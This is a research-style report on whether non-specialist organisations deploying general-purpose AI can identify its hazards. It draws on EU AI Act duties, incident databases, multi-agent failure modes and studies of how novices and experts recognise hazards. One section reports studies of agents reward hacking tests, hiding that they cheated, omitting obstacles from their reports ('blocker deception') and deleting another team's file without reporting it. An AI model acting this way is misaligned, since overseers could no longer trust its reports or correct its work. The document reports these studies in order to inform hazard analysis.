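# Can non-specialist deployers identify the hazards of general-purpose AI systems?

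## Deployers, hazards and how hazard-finding is measured

Hazard identification is the part of risk assessment in which people list what could go wrong with a system, before they judge how likely or serious each possibility is. Chemical plants and hospitals have done it for decades, usually with help from someone who understands the technology. General-purpose AI has brought the task to many organisations where nobody understands the technology. A deployer is an organisation that uses someone else's AI system in its own work. Examples include a clinic that lets an AI system draft answers to patients and a council that uses one to sort housing enquiries. A deployer's staff may be experts in their own field and still be non-specialists, meaning people without training in machine learning (building software from examples rather than hand-written rules).

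### From model developer to deployer

A general-purpose AI system is built on a model that can do many kinds of task, so its maker does not decide what it is used for. Usually, one company trains the model, and the same company or another turns it into a product by adding an interface, filters and perhaps tools. If the tools let it send messages or change records, the product is an AI agent. In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, a catalogue of AI risks for people who draft safety standards, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) call the company that develops the model an upstream provider and the company that markets a product containing it a downstream provider. The deployer then decides which records the system can open, whose requests it handles, and which member of staff checks the output before it is sent or used.

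The maker of a single-purpose product can do most of the hazard analysis itself. An infusion pump's designer knows it will deliver drugs to patients and can ask what happens if it delivers them too fast. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot do this for every use, because customers invent the uses afterwards. The developer may find in testing that the model sometimes makes up facts, but will not learn that patients at one clinic tend to mention chest pain at the end of messages about parking.

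Recital 93 in the preamble to the European Union's AI Act (available from the law firm Mishcon de Reya) relies on the same reasoning. It describes deployers as best placed to understand how a high-risk system will work in practice, and therefore able to identify significant risks that nobody foresaw in development. This supports the claim that deployers have information the developer lacks, but it gives no reason to think that they also have the knowledge of AI needed to identify many hazards.

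The Act's remedy is to have suppliers pass information down the supply chain. EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's agency for safety at work, lists Annex XII as covering the documentation that a model's provider owes to companies building systems on the model. Recital 72 (artificialintelligenceact.eu) calls for high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to understand them and meet their own duties. But the Annex XII documentation is only for companies that build on the model, and recital 72 concerns only high-risk systems. A clinic using an ordinary AI office assistant therefore depends largely on its contract and on what the supplier chooses to publish.

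### Hazard, harm and risk

A hazard is a condition or behaviour of a system that could lead to harm. Harm is the damage done, and risk is the likelihood and severity of that harm combined.

Suppose a clinic uses an AI agent to read patients' messages, draft replies and move appointments, and the agent occasionally copies an out-of-date dose from an old letter into a reply. That behaviour is the hazard, and the harm is a patient taking too much and falling ill. If one reply in 1,000 contains the error and the receptionist catches nine out of ten of these errors, one reply in 10,000 is sent with the wrong dose. The risk then depends on how many patients take that dose and how ill it makes them.

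Gipiškis and colleagues prefer the term "risk source" to "hazard", and they include things that people do or fail to do, as well as safeguards that do not work as planned. On that view, the clinic's second hazard is that the receptionist stops reading the drafts closely after a month of good ones, which someone could foresee without understanding machine learning.

### Three kinds of knowledge

Domain knowledge is knowledge of the work, the people and the setting. The receptionist has it and knows about the buried chest pain and the two patients with the same name.

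Technical knowledge is knowledge of how AI models and agents behave and fail. It includes knowing that a model cannot reliably distinguish its owner's instructions from instructions inside a message it is reading, so a stranger's email might cause the agent to cancel or disclose appointments. It also includes knowing that a supplier can replace the model behind a product, after which earlier test results may no longer hold.

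Knowledge of method means knowing how to divide a search for hazards into steps, what to ask at each step, how to record the answers and when to stop. Structured techniques, which are set procedures such as HAZOP and FMEA, give some of this knowledge to people who have never searched for hazards before.

A non-specialist deployer usually has only domain knowledge, but recognising some hazards also takes knowledge of how AI systems behave. To see the danger in the chest-pain message, the receptionist must know that patients write this way and suspect that the agent may move the appointment and overlook the symptom, which a human colleague would be unlikely to do. People with technical knowledge can also lack domain knowledge. Gipiškis and colleagues list the handling of data by people with no expertise in its subject as a separate source of risk.

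### What European law asks of deployers

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, softened one duty on deployers and postponed most of the others.

The softened duty concerns AI literacy and applies to every deployer. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, a copy of the Act's first chapter as amended, defines a deployer as any person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes, so a two-person firm counts. It defines AI literacy as the skills and understanding to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its risks and possible harm. Article 4 used to require deployers to ensure the AI literacy of their staff. It now requires them to take measures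 that support its development, but they need not guarantee any specific level in any individual. The European Union's amending regulation gives the burden on smaller enterprises as one reason for the change. Under this wording, a deployer can comply in full without employing anyone who could carry out a hazard analysis.

Deployers of high-risk systems have heavier duties. These systems are AI used for the purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and education, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. Article 26, as published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor the system in operation. A deployer with reason to think that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed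 must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend use. To meet this duty, the deployer needs someone who can recognise a hazard that the instructions may not mention.

Article 27, also on the AI Act Service Desk, comes closest to a duty to find hazards beforehand. It applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Before first using a high-risk system from Annex III (critical infrastructure is exempt), these deployers must assess its impact on fundamental rights. They must describe the process in which they will use the system, and how long and how often they will use it. They must also set out which groups of people are likely to be affected, the specific risks of harm to them, the arrangements for human oversight, and what they will do if the harm occurs.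 In similar cases, they may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider.

The harm step starts from the people affected and the information the provider has given, which suits an organisation with domain knowledge. But a fully completed assessment can still omit a hazard that the provider did not disclose and that only technical knowledge would reveal.

Articles 26 and 27 do not apply yet. The amended dates are 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market or in service by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Late technical standards are one reason for the delay. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines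 and published one harmonised standard, on quality management for providers.

Many deployers must also already comply with Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. It requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing of personal data that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. A clinic that passes patients' messages to an AI system would probably need one. The 2026 amendments allow a deployer to refer to that assessment, or copy parts of it, in its fundamental rights assessment. The AI Office, which handles the Act for the Commission, must supply a questionnaire template that allows this.

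A deployer can also become a provider without meaning to. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* includes Article 25, under which anyone who changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, including conformity assessment and a quality management system. A small firm that uses an ordinary chatbot to rank job applicants could fall under this rule once it applies. The original provider must then share the system's known limitations and failure modes, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. If it has, the firm takes on the provider's duties without any right under Article 25 to the original provider's information.

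Surveys can show whether deployers complete such assessments, but judging whether a completed assessment contains the hazards that matter requires a way to score it.

### Recall, precision and the reference list

Suppose the clinic's practice manager lists the new agent's hazards before anyone switches it on. To score that list, researchers need a reference list of hazards to compare it with. Recall is the share of hazards on the reference list that the analyst, here the manager, found. Precision is the share of the analyst's reported hazards that are valid.

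Suppose the reference list has 20 entries and the manager reports 12 hazards, eight of which match an entry. Recall is 8/20, or 40%. Reviewers then check the other four and reject three, such as a fear that the agent will issue prescriptions, which it has no means of doing. The fourth is a genuine hazard missing from the reference list. Nine of the 12 are therefore valid, and precision is 9/12, or 75%. If the scorer had assumed the list was complete, precision would have been 8/12, or 67%.

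It is easy to score well on recall or precision alone. An analyst who copies out a published catalogue of several hundred AI risks may reach high recall but leave the clinic with a document that nobody can act on. Reporting a single hazard correctly gives perfect precision but 5% recall.

A single recall figure can also hide which kinds of hazard non-specialists find and which they miss. Say 12 of the 20 hazards require knowledge of the clinic to identify and the other eight require knowledge of AI. If the manager finds seven clinic hazards and one AI hazard, recall is 58% for the first group and 13% for the second. If the clinic's own staff had written the reference list and included only the 12 hazards they could see, the same work would have scored 58% overall. Unless researchers weight hazards by severity, a missed overdose also lowers recall as much as a missed duplicate reminder.

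Even deciding what counts as a match takes judgement, so a strict scorer and a lenient one can get quite different recall from the same answers. If the manager writes "privacy", that could match several entries on the list or none. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) collected 1,612 risks from 65 published classifications and found that different classifications use similar terms, including "privacy", for different concepts. They also found that some categories were hazards and others were harms.

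### What stands in for the complete list

A more serious problem with recall is that its denominator should be every hazard of the system in that setting, and nobody has that list. Gipiškis and colleagues note that safety engineering assumes people make mistakes, so an analyst can never be certain of having found everything. They also warn against treating their own catalogue as exhaustive. If the clinic's agent had 40 hazards, the nine real hazards the manager found would give a recall of 22.5%.

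Studies therefore use a substitute for the complete list of hazards. Any substitute is most likely to omit the hazards that are hard to find, so studies will tend to overestimate recall.

One option is to pool the hazards that several experts find and use them as the reference list. Recall is then a useful measure of how close a novice comes to the experts, but it leaves out any hazard they all missed. For AI, experts could miss many hazards. Slattery and colleagues sorted the risks from existing classifications into 24 subdomains, and no single classification covered them all. The broadest covered 19, and the average was eight. Users' overreliance on AI, an obvious concern for a deployer, appeared in 32% of the documents, and risks from several AI systems interacting appeared in 5%. The classifications varied in scope, and some were not meant to be complete, so eight out of 24 is not an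 estimate of expert recall. The gaps are still a reason for caution about any reference list that comes from a single group of experts.

Researchers can instead run the system, or watch people work with it, and record the errors that occur. The resulting list contains only errors that actually happened. But a trial of a few weeks will seldom reveal a failure that happens once in 100,000 messages, even though such a failure may be fatal.

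Incident records list harms that have already happened. They are a demanding test of foresight because nobody devised the harms for the study. However, they include only harms that someone noticed, traced to the system and reported, and they contain few incidents involving a new type of agent.

A second team working separately on the same system makes it possible to estimate the total number of hazards without a prior list. Suppose one team finds 12 hazards, the other finds 10, and six appear in both sets. The second team found half of the first team's hazards. If it also found half of all the hazards, the total is 20 (12 × 10 ÷ 6). Together the teams found 16 different hazards, so about four remain. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. The method assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find, but the second assumption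 is false for most systems. Both teams find the obvious hazards, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. Two teams of clinic staff could find nearly the same hazards and both miss every hazard that takes technical knowledge to see.

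## Incidents with deployed AI and the knowledge needed to foresee them

The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) are public databases of reported harm involving AI. Contributors submit incidents, often from news coverage, and editors review them. The databases are a natural starting point for deployers, whose lists of hazards should cover at least the relevant kinds of failure that have already hurt somebody.

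### What the incident databases contain

In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) went through both databases by hand and kept the 499 incidents in which generative AI (AI that produces text, images, audio or video) was at fault. They did not use a third database, run by the OECD, because software compiles it.

Two of the researchers practised on a tenth of the incidents, coded the rest independently and settled every disagreement by discussion. For each incident they recorded up to two groups of people who suffered, up to two harms, and every contributing failure. Where a report did not establish whether anyone was harmed, they assumed that harm had occurred. For example, one chatbot had persuaded its user to have a dog put down, and they coded the case as if that decision had been wrong.

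In 301 of the 499 incidents (60%), at least one failure was in how someone used the system. Of these, 198 involved malicious use, much of it deepfakes (faked recordings or images of real people). The model's own behaviour was at fault in 118 incidents, including 56 in which it presented invented facts as true. The system's design was at fault in 112, mostly because developers collected data without consent. The most common harm was impersonation or identity theft (108 incidents), followed by political manipulation (95). Only nine incidents involved physical harm. Most incidents hurt people who had never used the system.

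Much of this has little to do with an ordinary deployer's own system. A clinic that installs an agent to answer messages is not producing deepfakes, although a fraudster might use a deepfake against its finance office. The smaller categories are more useful to the clinic. Besides the 56 incidents of invented facts, they include 80 in which people objected to AI doing something they expected a human to do, or to its use being hidden from them. In 36, the output did not suit the setting. In 23, someone used AI for work that requires professional training and did not check the result properly.

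These failures often combine. When people presented AI-generated falsehoods in court, Li and colleagues recorded both an invented fact and the user's failure to verify it, and judged that the harm required both. Someone in a law office could foresee this without any training in machine learning. They would need to know that chatbots invent things and how much a court relies on what its lawyers file.

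### What the databases leave out

The databases do not record how often AI systems are used. Fifty-six incidents of invented facts could come from thousands of conversations or from billions, so a clinic cannot use the figure to estimate how often its own system will invent facts. The clinic also cannot compare two hazards by their incident counts, because people report some hazards more readily than others. Li and colleagues expect deepfakes to be overreported because they make good news stories. Staff who use AI at work without permission have a reason to hide it, and companies do not have to publish the faults they find in testing.

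Harm that builds up over months is also unlikely to appear in either database, because both define an incident as a single event. Only one incident out of 499 lists overreliance on AI as a harm. If a receptionist gradually stopped reading the agent's drafts, the case would appear only after a patient was harmed and somebody publicised it.

Hindsight can also make an incident in a database look easier to foresee than it was. A person reading about a failure already knows which detail of the system mattered, whereas a practice manager looking at a new agent has to pick that detail out of hundreds. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the reports seldom contain enough information to establish what caused the harm.

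Users' complaints cover some failures too small for a newspaper to report. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving AI agents from public posts on sites popular with programmers. Its compilers used an AI model to label the reports and did not verify the events. The most common specific complaint was overeagerness, in 43% of reports, and 17% described a destructive action. Nearly four in five reports involved no damage or a loss the user could recover, while 3.4% involved severe harm.

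These reports are reasonable evidence of what people notice when they use an agent, but poor evidence about failures that leave no visible trace. Hidden backdoors, for instance, make up 0.4% of the reports, but a user would rarely be able to see one.

### What developers and researchers miss

If technical knowledge were enough, developers should be able to list most of the ways their models later cause harm. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues compared the risks developers list with the harms that have occurred. They collected 461,181 model cards from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Developers use these cards to describe a model's uses and limits, but only 64,116 of them (14%) had a section on risks, and 52,983 of those sections were the site's default template, left unfilled.

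The cards with real content contained 37,401 mentions of risk, counting repeats. Rao and colleagues compared these with 869 entries in the AI Incident Database and with 967 risks from an earlier version of the repository that Slattery and colleagues compiled from researchers' classifications. They used a language model to sort the mentions and incidents into categories. They checked a sample of 50 risks by hand and agreed with the model on 84%.

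Developers wrote mostly about bias and toxic output (44% of mentions) and the limits of the model's abilities (37%). Both are real concerns, accounting for 27% and 24% of incidents. Mentions and incidents match less well in the other categories.

| Type of risk | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
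| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone make up 15% of incidents. Rao and colleagues conclude that both developers and researchers neglect such harms, and suggest this is because the harms depend on human behaviour, which is hard to predict.

The evidence that researchers overlook malicious use is fairly weak. The figures measure the share of listed risks that concern malicious use, not the share of malicious incidents that the lists anticipated, and researchers who devote one in six of their listed risks to the subject have not overlooked it. The incident database may also exaggerate the problem, for the same reason that it overrepresents deepfakes. The developers' 4% is harder to explain away. One card for a video model lists "outputs realistic faces" as a risk, which is true but would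 not help a finance office realise that a video call from the director might be fake. Someone who knows how the office approves payments could work out the danger if they knew that such fakes were possible.

### When several agents work together

For agents, much of the available material comes from analysis and experiments rather than incident records. Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, has published two reports on what happens when agents interact. The first, by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, covers agents that all belong to one organisation. Its main claim is that agents which are safe individually may be unsafe together. It describes six failure modes, each with an invented example:

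- **Cascading reliability failures.** One agent makes a mistake and the others build on it. A forecasting agent reads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K". A second agent orders materials for 105,000 units, a third rearranges the factory's schedule, and a fourth books a fleet of lorries.
- **Communication failures between agents.** An agent managing a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning only that it is no longer about to fail. The agent that writes public notices announces that power is back, residents switch everything on, and the substation fails again.
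- **Monoculture collapse.** Five fraud-detection agents run on variants of the same model and all miss the same new scam. Their agreement looks like confirmation.
- **Conformity bias.** Agents repeat and strengthen an early claim until the whole group agrees on it. Here the error spreads through discussion, whereas in a monoculture the agents share it from the start.
- **Deficient theory of mind.** An agent does not allow for what the others know or are about to do. One orders stock for an expected surge in demand while another raises the price by 250%, and the stock does not sell.
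- **Mixed motive dynamics.** Agents with conflicting targets work against each other. One has to keep products available and the other has to limit the cash tied up in stock. When the second requires approval for orders above $10,000, the first splits its orders into purchases of $9,999.

A manager with no technical training might foresee the last of these from having watched sales and finance departments do much the same. The monoculture is harder to foresee, because the manager would have to ask which model each agent runs on and know why the answer matters.

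Invented examples show how a failure could happen but not how often it does. The sequel, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), cites some measurements. In one study, roughly a third of failures in multi-agent systems came from poor coordination between agents. Another compared more than 350 language models and found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A deployer who buys a second model to check the first therefore gets less protection than they might expect.

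The summary that accompanies the sequel, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), also describes a real case. In a public experiment, one agent referred to a contact list that did not exist and asked another to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied that it should hold 93 contacts. The other agents treated the file as evidence of a lost list and tried to recover it, even though people repeatedly told them that the list had never existed.

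The sequel sorts deployments into three tiers according to who governs the agents. Under singular governance, one organisation controls all the agents and can inspect or stop any of them. Under federated governance, several organisations connect their agents under agreed rules, and some agents may serve parties with opposing interests. In open environments, no central body sets rules, and an agent may be unable to tell who controls the agent it is dealing with. Each tier adds new hazards to those of the previous tier, and the deployer controls less of the system.

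For now, most deployers are probably in the first tier or have only one agent. The industry representatives whom Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 rarely connected agents on purpose. But a deployer can change tier without deciding to. If a patient uses a personal AI agent to book an appointment, the clinic's agent is dealing with an agent that the clinic does not govern. The message may look like any other, so reception staff could easily miss the change. Organisations with no in-house technical expertise can now buy ready-made agents, so there may be nobody else to notice it.

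### Measurements of agents that cheat or leave things out

Reward hacking is when an agent passes a check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how this behavior spreads, using 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents received programming problems in which one faulty test rejected correct code. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An agent could comply by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the fault.

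Only 7% of agents working alone cheated, but 94% did when a shared record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then had a cheat in their record, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 (34%) still cheated. Warnings worked better where the record did not show the cheat as accepted. One message from an honest agent reduced the number of cheating agents from 61 in 80 to 12, and a second reduced it to two.

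Vaid told some agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted. With that harmless-looking instruction, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with four of 68 without it. A practice manager could easily write something similar, such as "replies that pass the privacy check go straight to the patient", with no obvious reason to think it risky.

All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the percentages cannot be applied to office work. They also depend on the model. Claude Opus 5.5, from Anthropic, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

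Cheating rates differ widely between models in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026. The rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. It was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. It also describes a failure in which an agent, asked to free up space in shared storage, deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

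Two clinics with the same staff, tasks and instructions could face very different hazards because their suppliers chose different AI models.

Telling an agent not to cheat works only partly. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks and found that the strictest instructions reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but the instructions increased it for four models. Asking the agent afterwards whether it cheated is no more reliable. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on similar tasks cheated, and most did not admit it when asked.

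A low cheating rate does not rule out other faults. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Sol as the company's model for everyday work, and Gray Swan recorded cheating in only 1.1% of Sol's runs. A deployer would still need to ask whether an agent mentions obstacles to its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on this problem, which it calls "blocker deception".

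In a clinic, an agent with this fault might fail to open a referral letter, then summarise the patient's history without it and not mention the gap. The summary would look complete, so staff could use the system for months without finding the fault unless somebody compared summaries with the original files.

### Twelve hazards and what it takes to foresee them

The table below sorts twelve hazards from these sources by the main thing a person would need in order to foresee them. "Ordinary use" means having worked with the system, or a similar one, for a few weeks without training in machine learning. The sorting is a matter of judgement, and some hazards could reasonably fit another category.

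| Hazard | Main thing needed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| People find AI doing a task for which they expected a human | Domain knowledge | Li and colleagues |
| Staff act on output that a professional should have checked | Domain knowledge | Li and colleagues |
| Two departments' agents use one word in different senses | Domain knowledge | Reid and colleagues |
| Agents with conflicting targets get round an approval limit | Domain knowledge | Reid and colleagues |
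| The system presents invented facts as true | Ordinary use | Li and colleagues |
| Replies do not suit the setting | Ordinary use | Li and colleagues |
| An agent does more than its user asked | Ordinary use | Reward Hacking in the Wild |
| An outsider's message manipulates the system | Technical knowledge | Li and colleagues |
| Agents that check each other share the same blind spot | Technical knowledge | Reid and colleagues |
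| Agents copy a cheat even after a reviewer rejects it | Technical knowledge | Vaid |
| A change of model makes cheating more frequent | Technical knowledge | Gray Swan |
| An agent leaves an obstacle out of its report | Technical knowledge | OpenAI |

The four domain hazards depend on details that a model's developer would not know, such as which letters a school's parents expect a teacher to write personally. A short trial before launch would probably reveal the three hazards that arise in ordinary use, at least in their common forms.

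The five technical hazards differ in how much knowledge a deployer needs to foresee them. One sentence can explain to a practice manager that two agents running on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, even if the manager doesn't understand how a language model works. The manager can then ask the supplier which model each agent uses. Manipulative messages and missing obstacles are similarly easy to explain. But somebody has to test a particular model to find out how often it cheats. A deployer can look up a published result only if the supplier discloses which model the product runs on and says when it changes.

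Several of the hazards also take more than one kind of knowledge to foresee. In the example of the $10,000 approval limit, a manager who knows how the company buys its stock would still have to suspect that an agent might split an order to stay below the limit. The count of five technical hazards out of twelve is not a reliable estimate of how much a non-specialist would miss. Researchers tend to study agent failures that surprise them, so a table drawn from their work will contain more hazards that are hard to foresee than a clinic's own list would.

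## Comparisons of novices and experts at recognising hazards

Sorting AI hazards by the knowledge needed to foresee them is largely a matter of judgement, but in construction, nursing, electrical work and driving, researchers have measured which hazards novices and experts notice. They showed participants a scene, asked what was dangerous in it and compared the answers with a reference list. The participants had no structured technique to follow, so their scores measure what people notice unaided.

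### Construction workers

Uddin, Albert and colleagues (2020) recruited 287 workers from 57 American workplaces for *Hazard Recognition Patterns Demonstrated by Construction Workers*. Each worker looked at two photographs of building sites, drawn at random from a set of 16, and reported the hazards they saw. Seventeen safety professionals with more than 300 years of combined experience had examined the photographs together to compile the reference list. They found 120 hazards and classified them by the kind of energy that would do the harm. Uddin and colleagues dropped three categories that had only one or two hazards each, which left 115 hazards.

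| Category | Typical examples | Hazards on the list | Average share of workers who recognised each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity | Unprotected edges, tools that could fall | 46 | 60% |
| Electrical | Overhead power lines, open panels | 9 | 44% |
| Temperature | Hot surfaces, flammable substances | 10 | 43% |
| Motion | Moving heavy equipment | 27 | 43% |
| Pressure | Gas cylinders, unstable soil in a trench | 5 | 15% |
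| Chemical | Asbestos, fumes | 13 | 9% |
| Radiation | Ultraviolet light from welding | 5 | 5% |

Recall averaged about 43% across all 115 hazards. The workers had spent an average of 13 years in the industry, so inexperience does not explain why they missed hazards.

The obvious explanation for the pattern is that some hazards are easier to see. An unprotected edge looks dangerous, whereas a board containing asbestos looks like any other board. Uddin and colleagues did not test this. They suggest instead that workers may notice the hazards they have heard most about, since American safety campaigns concentrate on falls, moving objects and electrocution. Temperature hazards do not fit that explanation, because the main training programme leaves them out and workers still recognised them about as often as electrical ones. The cause affects what training deployers would need. If workers miss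 chemical hazards because they hear little about them, a short briefing might help a clinic's staff recognise the equivalent AI hazards. If workers miss them because nothing looks wrong, staff would also have to learn which signs to look for.

The professionals pooled their findings and used the list of energy types as a prompt, while each worker answered alone and without it, so the 43% does not measure the gap between a worker and a safety professional. A professional working alone without the list would probably have missed some of the 115 too.

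### Nurses and hazards that take two steps

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Patient safety in the 'Room of Horrors' simulation*, compared people at different stages of the same career. The researchers planted 11 hazards in a mock hospital room in Korea. Each participant had ten minutes alone with a mannequin and the electronic record of the patient it represented, a 72-year-old woman recovering from stomach surgery.

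Six of the hazards, such as unlocked bed wheels, could be seen directly. The other five required two steps of reasoning. In one, the patient was receiving paracetamol for pain although her laboratory results showed raised liver enzymes. To recognise the hazard, a nurse had to connect the two facts and know that paracetamol can harm the liver.

| Group (30 people each) | Average nursing experience | Visible hazards found (of 6) | Two-step hazards found (of 5) | Total (of 11) |
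|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Still in training | 2.1 | 1.0 | 3.1 (28%) |
| Novice nurses | 4 months | 2.5 | 0.8 | 3.4 (31%) |
| Experienced nurses | 38 months | 3.2 | 1.3 | 4.5 (41%) |

After adjusting for age, sex and earlier training, Lee and colleagues found that the experienced nurses did better on both kinds of hazard, while novice nurses did no better than students. About three years on the wards therefore meant finding roughly one more hazard out of 11. The experienced nurses still missed almost three-quarters of the two-step hazards. They had at most five years in the job, though, so the result is weak evidence of what a patient-safety specialist would find. Participants also had only ten minutes, and commonly asked for longer.

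Lee and colleagues also cite an American hospital study in which staff easily noticed things that should not have been there, such as two different wristbands, but often failed to notice when something was missing, such as a warning sign. Staff face the same difficulty when an AI summary leaves out a referral letter.

### Years of work and expert performance

Large gaps in hazard recognition remained after thirteen years on building sites and after three years on hospital wards, which raises the question of whether more experience would close them. In *An Investigation on the Influence of Operation Experience on Virtual Hazard Perception*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2022) tested 25 electrical workers on three computer-drawn scenes containing 17 hazards, while eye-tracking glasses recorded where they looked. Five were experts in electrical safety, ten had worked with electricity for at least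 five years, and ten were newly qualified, with less than a year's experience.

The experts missed the fewest hazards and searched fastest, and in the simplest scene they found every hazard. The experienced workers missed significantly fewer hazards than the newcomers, so their recall was higher. They were not significantly better on precision, the share of a worker's reported hazards that were correct, which the paper calls "accuracy". On both measures they fell short of the experts. Li, Jiang and colleagues conclude that years of work do not necessarily help people recognise hazards, but their data only partly support this. There were only five experts, and the paper gives no criteria for choosing them, so it cannot show what made them better.

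There is much more research on driving. *Literature Review on Hazard Perception Tests* (Raftery and Wundersitz, 2026) reviews this research for Austroads, the association of Australian and New Zealand transport agencies. In most studies, experienced drivers notice hazards sooner than novices or predict them better, though three found no difference. The skill also seems to affect crash risk. Among 20,822 young Australian drivers, those who had failed the official test at least twice had 1.83 times the crash risk of those who passed first time.

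The size of the gap between novices and experienced drivers is harder to establish. One study counted people with nearly eight years of driving as novices, while another counted people with one year as experienced. Test developers also commonly keep only the video clips on which experienced drivers do better than novices. Some keep only hazards that at least 85% of experienced drivers identify. Tests built this way show a gap almost by design and cannot reveal the hazards that experienced drivers also miss.

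Part of the experienced driver's advantage is speed. *The neural basis of hazard perception differences between novice and experienced drivers* reports an experiment in which novices took 3.6 seconds on average to react to a hazard and experienced drivers took 1.3. Experienced drivers also do better on tests that cut the film to black just as a hazard begins to develop and ask what happens next. The difference disappeared in two studies that froze the picture and left it on the screen. Raftery and Wundersitz suggest that the freeze warns viewers that something is about to happen and gives them time to look for it. A practice manager who assesses an agent before launch has days to think, so slowness should matter less than for a receptionist who checks the agent's drafts between phone calls.

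Even experienced drivers find partly hidden hazards harder to recognise. Sun and Hua (2019), in *Effects of hazard types on drivers' risk rating and hazard response*, showed 24 clips to 40 novices and 35 drivers with an average of 13 years' experience. In half the clips, something hid the hazard for part of the time, as when a pedestrian stepped out in front of a stopped bus. The experienced drivers responded to more hazards of both kinds, and did so faster, but both groups were slower with the partly hidden hazards and missed more of them. The experienced drivers were also about 16 years older on average, so the comparison cannot fully separate driving experience from age.

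### What experts have learned

Experts know where to look for hazards. *Self-explaining roads*, a review of research on vision and road design, describes an experiment in which every driver looked at the conspicuous objects in a film of a road, but only experienced drivers looked at inconspicuous ones that were crucial to safe driving. Through practice, they had learned where trouble tends to come from. Novices tended to scan every type of road the same way.

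People can look at a hazard and still not recognise it. Arihisa, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancy Between Gaze Fixation and Risk Perception in Fall Risk Scenarios*, gave 23 healthcare professionals and 25 final-year students ten seconds to mark what might make a patient fall in each of five drawings. The two groups spent similar amounts of time looking at 19 of the 20 hazards compared. Yet in a drawing of a patient being helped to the toilet, students were 2.68 times as likely as professionals to look at a hazard and not mark it. The true difference is probably smaller, because the researchers excluded professionals, but not students, who scored below a set standard. Even so, the students' main difficulty seems to have been understanding what they saw.

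Recognising hazards depends on knowing how harm comes about. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* summarises research showing that experts group cases by underlying principles and novices by surface details. A novice might regard a wrong dose in one AI draft and a made-up cancellation fee in another as unrelated errors. Someone who knows that language models produce plausible text whether or not it is true would recognise both as the same hazard and expect it elsewhere.

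Experts also search in a sensible order. The electrical experts began with faults in wiring and earthing, which could cause the worst accidents, then moved from the equipment to the surroundings. The newcomers began with the surroundings, returned to places they had already checked and spent time on safe areas. The workers with at least five years' experience also started with the equipment but still missed more hazards than the experts, so search order cannot explain the whole difference. However, a search order is much easier to write down for someone else than patterns learned over years.

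### How feedback builds expertise

*Developing Decision-Making Expertise in Professional Sports Staff* describes two conditions that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein proposed for trustworthy expert intuition. The environment must be regular enough for the same signs to precede the same outcomes, and people must be able to learn those patterns from timely, reliable feedback.

These conditions suggest another explanation for the construction results. A worker who trips or touches a hot pipe discovers the hazard at once, but one who breathes in asbestos fibres may fall ill decades later. Trenches collapse too rarely for most workers to learn from seeing it happen. On this explanation, people would learn about gravity and heat from 13 years on building sites but very little about chemicals, which roughly matches the scores. Uddin and colleagues did not test this idea, but it explains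 the results for temperature hazards better than the safety campaigns do.

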